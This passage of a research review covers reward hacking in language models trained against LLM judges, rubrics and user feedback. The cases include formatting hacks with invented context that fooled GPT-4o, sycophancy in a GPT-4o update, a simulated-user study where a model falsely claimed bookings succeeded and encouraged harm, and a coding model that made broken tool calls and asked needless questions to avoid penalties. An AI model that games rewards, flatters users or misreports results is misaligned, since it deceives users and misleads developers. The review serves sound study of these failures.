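The published experiments also cover a narrow range of models. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveys 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, including rubrics. Of the 46 that trained a generator, 44 used a Qwen model, and few used a model with more than 32 billion parameters.

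### How generators exploit a rubric

Mahmoud and colleagues distinguished two ways a rubric reward can fail. The judge can mark a criterion as met when it isn't, or the rubric can leave out something important. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and science rubrics, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models then checked the judge's verdicts.

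At regular intervals, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly credited criteria that the whole panel rejected. With the weaker judge, this share rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. With the stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28%, with no upward trend. Both judges made the same kinds of mistakes, such as crediting a response that met only half of a two-part criterion, and in similar proportions.

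The stronger judge didn't solve the other problem. The panel preferred the trained generator's medical responses on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the untrained generator's on 78.4% when it didn't. On scales from 1 to 7, training had raised completeness by 1.07 points but lowered factual correctness by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics caused this by mostly rewarding things a response should contain. Such criteria carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. Listing every way an answer could mislead is much harder than listing the facts it should include.

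*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum instead. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics and measured coverage, the score on detailed criteria like those used in training, and appropriateness, the score on separate criteria that doctors had agreed on. They then changed how the program combined the answers.

| Reward | Coverage | Appropriateness |
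|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Same criteria in groups, where a group counts only if all its criteria hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups, each with a condition that cancels its credit | 35.0 | 36.8 |

When the reward is a weighted sum, a generator can make up for failing a difficult criterion by meeting easy ones. The generator trained this way answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters but failed both of the doctors' criteria. The researchers could see this incentive before training. Adding the name of a checklist item to an answer, without explanation, raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

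Grouping questions would separate the scores of the two responses about burns. If the questions about water and butter formed one group worth 8 points, response B would lose all 8 and fall to 0.33, while response A would stay at 0.75.

The two explanations are compatible. Grouping the unchanged criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so summing them caused part of the loss. The rest may come from what the rubrics left out, since all the trained generators remained below the untrained one. A KL penalty restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to nearly stop the generator from learning.

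The damage also depends on the task. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell in medicine, science and dialogue but rose by 16 points in writing. Two judges that were given no rubric also almost always preferred the trained generator's writing. The researchers couldn't explain why writing was different.

### When the exploitation starts, and attempts to prevent it

A model can train for hundreds of steps before it exploits a flaw in the judge. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) planted known flaws in a rubric reward by adding a bonus of 0.5 for an irrelevant feature, such as particular words or self-praise. Qwen3-4B learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. It never did so in the other two, perhaps because it rarely produced the feature at the start.

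Exploitation began sooner when the feature tended to appear in good responses early in training. This suggests that a stray "yes" would spread fastest in a task where good outputs already tend to contain the word. A short run without problems is therefore weak evidence that a reward is safe.

Yang and colleagues tried to prevent exploitation by removing a random part of each rubric at every training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion then earns nothing whenever that criterion is missing. They trained Qwen3-8B with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger second judge. Without the random removal, the score from Claude on medical questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the score from GPT-4o-mini kept rising.

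Dropping about half the criteria raised the second judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science. This slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, the score still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 points when all the criteria were kept. The method also would not help against a text that the judge approves on every criterion, because that text gets full marks on any part of the rubric.

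Other methods act before training or help developers decide when to stop. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in the rubrics before training. Mahmoud and colleagues developed a stopping signal that needs no second judge. They had the generator write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less likely it was to write the same responses without the rubric. This gap shrinks as the generator learns to meet the rubric's criteria without seeing them. With the weaker judge, the gap stopped shrinking within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's scores, while the training reward was still rising. Mahmoud and colleagues ran each main setting only once.

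None of these generators ended up writing only "yes". Yang and colleagues found that, late in the runs without dropout, the outputs were mostly repeated headers and placeholder lists, which satisfied criteria about structure but contained little information.

### Do more questions prevent a collapse to yes?

That depends on whether a text draws the word "yes" from the judge or makes the judge give whichever answer is favourable.

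For example, a reward might use two equally weighted questions about a story: "Is this story engaging?", where "yes" is good, and "Is this story confusing?", where "no" is good. The reward is the average probability of the good answers.

| Text | Probability of "yes" to "engaging" | Probability of "yes" to "confusing" | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| An honest story | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.85 |
| A text that draws "yes" to any question | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.50 |
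| A text that makes the judge favourable | 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.999 |

Like Gallego's question about repetition, the second question removes the advantage of text that makes the judge answer "yes" to everything. It doesn't help against text that biases the judge in its favour, and adding more questions wouldn't either if the judge answered all of them favourably. The invented policy in the Meta and Yale experiment is probably an example of such text, because it led the judge to treat the refusal as correct.

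The weights also affect which text scores higher. If the first question counts nine times as much as the second, the honest story gets 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.89, while the text that draws "yes" to everything gets 0.9 × 0.999 + 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.899. In the burn example, Response B got "yes" to all four questions and still scored 0.75.

Even equal weights may not be enough when a task is hard. A text that draws "yes" to everything earns half the available reward, more than an honest response that meets only 30% of the criteria. That figure is realistic, since the untrained generator in one of the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues met only 27.6%, by weight, of the criteria for what a response should contain. Under a stricter rule, the judge would answer a question about each criterion in both forms, and the response would get credit only if both answers were good. A text that always drew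 "yes" would earn nothing, but the judge would have to answer twice as many questions.

Many rubrics lack this partial protection. Gunjal and colleagues included common mistakes in theirs, but worded them positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so "yes" was always the good answer. All the weights in the datasets used by Mahmoud and colleagues were also positive. In both cases, a text that made the judge agree with every item would get the maximum reward. When Gunjal and colleagues removed the items about mistakes, the HealthBench score stayed at 37.2%. This comparison didn't test mixed polarity, because "yes" was the good answer for the removed items too.

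Mixing polarity also makes it easier to get a sign wrong. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training with negated rubrics lowered a score from 23.4 to 2.9, whereas training with incomplete rubrics did much less harm.

### Averaging several judges or taking the lowest score

A rubric still relies on one judge, and a single text can distort all of that judge's answers at once. Adding judges helps if at least one of them gives such a text a low score. Suppose three judges give an honest story 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80, and give a page of "yes" 0.999, 0.999 and 0.20. The story averages 0.85 and the page 0.73. Using the lowest score as the reward widens the gap, with 0.80 for the story and 0.20 for the page. But if the third judge also gives the page 0.999, the page earns the higher reward under either rule.

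Coste, Anwar and colleagues tried both approaches with conventional reward models in 2023 and found that they reduced overoptimisation. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues found that such ensembles reduce reward exploitation but don't eliminate it, because the models can share errors, as the judges in *Beyond Consensus* did.

Some developers instead combine several models' scores before training the generator. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) had several leading models score the same responses, then trained a single judge on the median score for each criterion. This removes some of the individual models' errors from the judge's training data, but the generator still has only one judge to exploit.

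### How many independent votes a jury is worth

In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (July 2026), Yang, Hou and Yang measured how often judges make the same mistakes. They sampled several verdicts from the same model and took a majority vote. The task was to pick the better of two responses in LLMBar, a set of 419 deliberately difficult examples. A correlation of 0 would mean that the votes' errors were independent, and 1 would mean that the votes were always right or wrong together. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for copies of Qwen3 judges, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for copies of MiniMax judges.

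A standard formula from statistics converts these figures into a number of independent votes. If *K* votes are equally reliable and any two have correlation ρ, their average is as noisy as the average of *n* independent votes, where:

n = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

| Jury | Independent votes in a jury of 5 | Independent votes in an unlimited jury |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of a Qwen3 judge | 1.02 to 1.05 | 1.03 to 1.06 |
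| Copies of a MiniMax judge | 1.31 to 1.37 | 1.42 to 1.51 |

Five copies of a Qwen3 judge are therefore worth barely more than one vote, and adding more copies hardly helps. If each judge is right 70% of the time, the majority of five independent votes would be right 84% of the time. Under the researchers' model of correlated votes, the majority would be right only 70% of the time at a correlation of 0.95 and 71% at 0.68.

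The model fits the researchers' data well. On LLMBar, its predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 0.8 percentage points, while predictions that assumed independent votes were off by 7.8. The researchers also report that the smallest Qwen3 judge improved only from 46.3% with one vote to 48.2% with five. This is weak evidence that correlated votes limit a jury's gains, because a judge that is wrong more than half the time would do even worse with independent votes, at about 43%.

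If the judge answers without reasoning first, sampling several verdicts from it adds nothing to a soft yes/no reward, which already uses the probability of "yes" that those verdicts would estimate.

Using different models helps more, but not in proportion to their number. Yang and colleagues found that juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their votes were independent. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models were equivalent to about two independent votes. By the formula above, that corresponds to an average correlation of about 0.44. Smarter ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap to independent voting. In another study they cite, a method that accounted for shared errors beat majority voting on most benchmarks and blocked two of the empty answers that fool many judges. Neither study trained a generator against the combined judges.

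### Cheap decision models make the same mistakes

Typed decision models write no text, so they might seem different enough from ordinary judges to catch those judges' errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested this in September and October 2026 by comparing two decision models, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three inexpensive language models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek. Each judge made 5,003 decisions, applying rubrics to material from seven benchmarks with human ratings.

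The decision models were good substitutes for the language models. Each was significantly less accurate in at most 6 of 27 comparisons, while the language models cost 16 to 357 times as much, depending on the comparison.

But the judges often made the same errors. When Jev was wrong and most confident, the language models gave the same wrong answer 96.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% if their errors had been independent. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 47.9%. More expensive models from the same three companies also made these errors.

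Some of the shared errors may be differences in how people and models use a rating scale. On six of the seven sets with graded ratings, Jev and all three language models gave lower ratings on average than people did. The human raters may have followed conventions that the rubrics didn't state. On one set, always giving the same rating matched the human ratings 60.0% of the time, more often than Jev or any of the language models did.

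Rao and Callison-Burch also tried using a decision model first and passing its uncertain cases to a language model. This saved money, but even with the best possible thresholds, the combination was at most 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the best single judge. A second judge helps only where it is right and the first is wrong, so developers should test it on bad outputs that the first judge accepted, including outputs from late in a training run.

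## Failures found in ordinary training runs and in a released product

Jinyan Su (2026), in *When the Judge Gets Played*, describes a training run that seemed to raise a small model's accuracy on factual questions from about 5% to about 95%. The model had learned to write wrong answers in a form that the judge accepted, and its real accuracy had not improved. Su found this failure by accident while training models to decline questions they can't answer.

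### A sudden jump in one run out of 16

The project trained four models, each with four mixtures of rewards. In 12 of the 16 runs, some or all of the reward came from GPT-4o, which checked the model's answers to questions from the HotpotQA dataset against reference answers. It gave 1 to answers it marked "correct" and 0 to those it marked "incorrect" or "not attempted". The training algorithm, GRPO, reinforces answers that score above the average for their question.

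Su also tested the models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions not used in training. But GPT-4o graded this test too, so a style that misled it in training could also mislead it here. Fifteen of the sixteen runs looked normal. In the other, which trained Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA alone, the SimpleQA score stayed near 5% for about 400 steps and then climbed to about 95% within a few hundred more. The HotpotQA score rose from about 30% to about 95% in the same period.

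### How Su found the cause

Su first searched each response for the reference answer or its main words. The table gives the results for 150 SimpleQA questions at the end of training.

| Model | Responses containing the reference answer | Responses GPT-4o accepted | Accepted responses without the reference answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, trained on HotpotQA alone | 6.7% | 31.3% | 85% |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 8.0% | 5.3% | 12% |
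| Qwen3-4B, trained on mixed rewards | 10.0% | 4.7% | 29% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained on HotpotQA alone | 4.0% | 4.0% | 33% |

The 6.7% is a share of all 150 responses, although Su's summary gives it as a share of the accepted ones. GPT-4o accepted 47 responses, and about 40 of them lacked the reference answer. The training curve reached about 95%, but the score here is 31.3%, which is still almost six times the starting score. Su doesn't explain the difference.

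Su's second check was whether GPT-4o had graded inconsistently. When it judged the same responses five times, the SimpleQA score stayed between 32% and 34%. At least 95% of responses got the same grade every time, so a majority vote among repeated verdicts would not have helped.

Su then read the responses and counted their features. On HotpotQA, 59% of them contained headings, compared with at most 22% in any other run. An invented section labelled "Key context" appeared in 55%, compared with at most 13% elsewhere.

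Finally, Su had GPT-4o rewrite the responses, adding headings and bullet points but keeping the same answers, and judged them again. The untrained model's SimpleQA score rose from 5.3% to 17.3%. The suspect model's score rose from 31.3% to 41.3% on SimpleQA but fell from 50.7% to 46.7% on HotpotQA. When a newer OpenAI model did the rewriting, the untrained model reached 20.0% and the suspect model scored slightly lower on both tests.

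Su concludes that the suspect model's high scores came entirely from its formatting, but the test doesn't establish that. Rewriting left the untrained model well short of 31.3%. The invented context may explain part of the difference, and it is more than formatting because it gives the judge false evidence for the answer. The rewriting models may also have corrected some answers despite their instructions. Su doesn't report searching the rewritten responses for the reference answers, which would have revealed any such corrections.

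### The simpler judge

The original judge's prompt was OpenAI's long SimpleQA grading template, with worked examples and rules for cases such as typos and hedged answers. Su replaced it with a five-line prompt for judging whether the predicted answer means the same as the reference answer. The new judge replies with one word, "correct" or "incorrect", and its sampling temperature is 0, so it picks the most likely reply. Su has since trained many more models and has not seen the behaviour again.

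This is encouraging, but only one of the 12 runs against the old judge had failed. If each run had a one in 12 chance of failing, 12 more runs would all succeed 35% of the time by luck. It would take 35 successful runs to bring that chance below 5%, and Su doesn't say how many runs succeeded with the new judge. The new judge also scores both training and evaluation, so a gradual failure could go unnoticed unless someone keeps searching for the reference answers.

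### Jokes that the judge found funny

Jokes have no reference answer. *Generating the funniest joke with RL according to GPT-4.1*, a post on the forum LessWrong, used GRPO to train Qwen3-8B to write jokes, with GPT-4.1's scores as the reward. When GPT-4.1 only had to rate how funny a joke was from 1 to 5, Qwen kept repeating classic jokes. A later, more detailed rubric also rewarded originality.

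The reward rose, and the typical joke became a string of absurdities. Qwen also learned to add "bonus jokes" at the end, which GPT-4.1 rewarded. One joke with a bonus about a tiny alien spaceship got 6 out of 10 for humour and 7 out of 10 for originality, and the author disagreed with both scores.

The author next had GPT-4.1 score only humour, but told it to take originality into account. The reward rose again, and the best jokes got 9 out of 10. The author still didn't find them funny, and noticed that GPT-4.1 seemed to give high scores to jokes about people being scammed by the devil. The author then trained again from an earlier checkpoint, and called the winning joke "garbage".

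Changing the judge's instructions had inconsistent effects. One reader asked Claude for its opinion of the last joke and got a 6 out of 10. The score fell to 3 after the reader explained that some of the jokes would be bad and asked for complete honesty. A second reader tried something similar and got a 7. Nobody collected ratings from a panel of people, so the only evidence that the jokes were bad is the opinions of the author and a few readers.

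The comments also describe the reverse experiment, in which phi-4-reasoning tried to write the least funny joke and o4-mini scored it. One output that scored 10 out of 10 opened with a question about why a coffee bean had failed at prom, then repeated a nonsense syllable dozens of times. Of all these cases, this one looks most like a page of "yes", though the score was arguably correct because the task was to be unfunny and gibberish isn't funny. The output ended by calling itself "universally regarded as one of the least funny jokes", a favourable verdict similar to the note that praised a refusal in the Meta and Yale experiment.

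### A word that spread through ChatGPT

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how a reward made one word more common in a commercial product. After the launch of GPT-5.1, ChatGPT's use of "goblin" rose by 175%. OpenAI later found that an optional "Nerdy" personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of mentions of the word, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

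A reward meant to encourage the personality also favoured creature words. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, it gave higher scores to outputs containing "goblin" or "gremlin" than to other outputs for the same problem. OpenAI doesn't say what kind of model supplied this reward, so it may not have been a prompted judge.

The reward applied only when the Nerdy personality was on, but the habit spread to responses without that personality. OpenAI thinks reusing the model's outputs as training examples reinforced the habit. The company removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and had picked up the habit too. A stray "yes" could carry over in the same way if developers train a later model on the original run's outputs, even if they stopped that run early.

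### The GPT-4o update and the thumbs-up button

Mowshowitz had argued that a human judge would eventually lose patience with a generator that kept saying "yes", but people are more patient with flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, that praised and agreed with users far too readily. According to the RLHF Book lecture, when a user claimed to feel like both a god and a prophet, the model replied, "That's incredibly powerful."

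In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), reports that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Offline tests of the new model generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said it felt slightly off. OpenAI's launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company released the model because those users had responded well. The rollout finished on Friday, 25 April. Late on Sunday the company changed the model's instructions to reduce the sycophancy, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version.

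*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Users in the trial preferred the new version of ChatGPT and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI wrote that its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy, but three employees told the reporters that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a channel to discuss that problem.

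The version that OpenAI restored was also sycophantic, and the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that "the last couple of" updates had gone wrong. If the trial compared the new model with that version, it could have detected only the increase in flattery. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* quotes Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher who worked on InstructGPT, as calling any use of thumbs-up data risky. Some users remained attached to GPT-4o. OpenAI withdrew it when GPT-5 came out, restored it after paying users asked for more time, and then announced that it would remove the model from ChatGPT in February 2026 (OpenAI, 2026).

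### Hearts for saying goodbye

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, varied only the weight of one reward, whereas OpenAI changed several things at once. Users of Meta's chatbot can give a reply a heart, and about 0.1% of replies get one. The researchers trained a reward model to predict hearts, then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, giving this reward a different weight in each. All three versions also trained on the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. Each then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

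| Weight on hearts | Change in hearts received | Replies containing "bye" | Change in helpfulness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 0.72% | baseline |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 2.0% | −4% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 2.8% | −16% |

The version with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye on every turn, even when the user typed gibberish. People often give a heart at the end of a conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive one in the training data.

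The goodbyes explain little of the 28% increase in hearts. If they still received twice as many hearts as other replies, raising their share by about 2 percentage points would raise the number of hearts by only about 2%. Most of the increase probably came from a more cheerful tone, which is harder to recognise as a fault.

The reward model was good at predicting what users would like. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the hearts that users gave, and hearts rose after training. The problem was that hearts are a poor measure of whether a reply was useful.

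### Simulated users who could be won over

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) deliberately tested what can happen when some users reward bad behaviour. Their main generator was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which already had safety training. Other language models played the users and gave each conversation a thumbs up or down. In each of several rounds, the generator had new conversations and then trained on the ratings.

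Within a few rounds, the generator learned to encourage simulated users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. In another task, a booking tool always failed, but the user couldn't see the error. There, the generator learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

The researchers then made only 2% of the users in the therapy conversations reward harmful encouragement. The prompts described these users as gullible or dependent on the chatbot, and the others as independent. The generator learned to give harmful encouragement to the 2% and continued to treat the rest properly. The result also held when the prompts didn't call the susceptible users gullible.

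Even a small group of susceptible users is enough to make targeted harmful encouragement raise the average reward. Suppose 2% of users are susceptible, and harmful encouragement raises the reward by 0.5 with them and lowers it by 0.5 with the rest. A generator that encourages everyone changes its average reward by 0.02 × 0.5 − 0.98 × 0.5 = −0.48. If it can tell the groups apart and encourages only the susceptible users, it gains 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. Making the group smaller shrinks the gain and probably slows learning, but encouraging only those users is still the best strategy.

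This generator scored no differently from the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. Adding safety examples to the training data improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm, even when they made up 75% of the data. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before each round of training stopped the generator from lying about bookings, but it learned to talk users out of booking instead.

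Language models played the users, so this is strictly another experiment on training against language-model judges, and it can't show how many real people would reward such behaviour. Williams and colleagues argue that a small minority would be enough, and cite *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* as evidence from real people. That evidence is weaker now that Fluri and colleagues have found the faults described earlier. They also report in their ICLR Blogposts article that the original code cut off about 35% of the prompts in the programming task.

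### Learning from what users do next

A developer can also reward the results of a user's work instead of asking for approval. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how the company Cursor trains its coding model on the behaviour of live users, with a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the model's edits were 2.28% more likely to remain in the user's code, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%.

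The model still found ways to avoid low rewards. At first, the program discarded any example in which the model called a tool incorrectly, so the model learned to avoid the penalty by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the program didn't penalise it for code it hadn't written. Cursor changed the reward in both cases.

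Both of these failures came from the program that turned users' behaviour into a reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that users who need working code are harder to fool than a benchmark. That may be true, but users can't correct the model if the program discards their complaints.

### How people noticed

| Case | What earned extra reward | How the outputs looked | What revealed the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
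| Qwen3-4B on HotpotQA | headings and invented context | orderly, detailed, wrong | a sudden jump in the score |
| Jokes for GPT-4.1 | absurdity and bonus jokes | disjointed | the author read them |
| ChatGPT's goblins | creature words | normal apart from odd metaphors | complaints and word counts |
| GPT-4o update | agreement and praise | warm and fluent | complaints after release |
| Meta's hearts | cheerfulness and farewells | friendly, sometimes too quick to end | reading samples and counting "bye" |
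| Simulated users | harmful encouragement and false claims | normal for most users | researchers tested for it |
| Cursor's coding model | broken tool calls and needless questions | faulty or overcautious | monitoring, at least for the questions |

Anyone who opens a sample will notice a page of "yes". A wrong answer with neat headings looks good until someone checks the facts, which Su could do only because the questions had known answers. Flattery is even harder to catch, because a single warm reply may be appropriate. The fault becomes clear when someone compares many replies or sees the model give the same praise to a bad idea.

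The jump in Su's scores aroused suspicion because it was large and sudden. A steady rise from 5% to 15% over the whole run might have been mistaken for learning, even if the extra answers had been just as wrong.

### How often it happens and what causes it

People publish such cases because they are striking, and rarely write about runs in which nothing went wrong. Failures that nobody noticed also go unreported. Su's project does report its total, one failure in 12 runs, but even if all the runs were equally likely to fail, that result is compatible with a true failure rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 38%.

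EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* reports that its researchers deliberately tried to produce high rates of cheating in coding runs, but failed in every run they could feasibly study. Many of the apparent cheats were honest attempts with bugs that the tests had missed. A gap between the reward and a stricter check therefore shows that the reward is wrong, but not that the generator has learned to exploit it.

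Finding the cause is easier when developers change one thing at a time. Han and colleagues could attribute the extra goodbyes to the reward for hearts because only that reward's weight differed between their models. Su changed the judge's instructions, possible answers and sampling temperature together, so any of these changes might have mattered. OpenAI called its explanation of the GPT-4o update an early assessment, and wrote that each change had looked beneficial when tested on its own. Separating the effects of those changes would require repeating the training with one change left out each time, and OpenAI reported no such runs.
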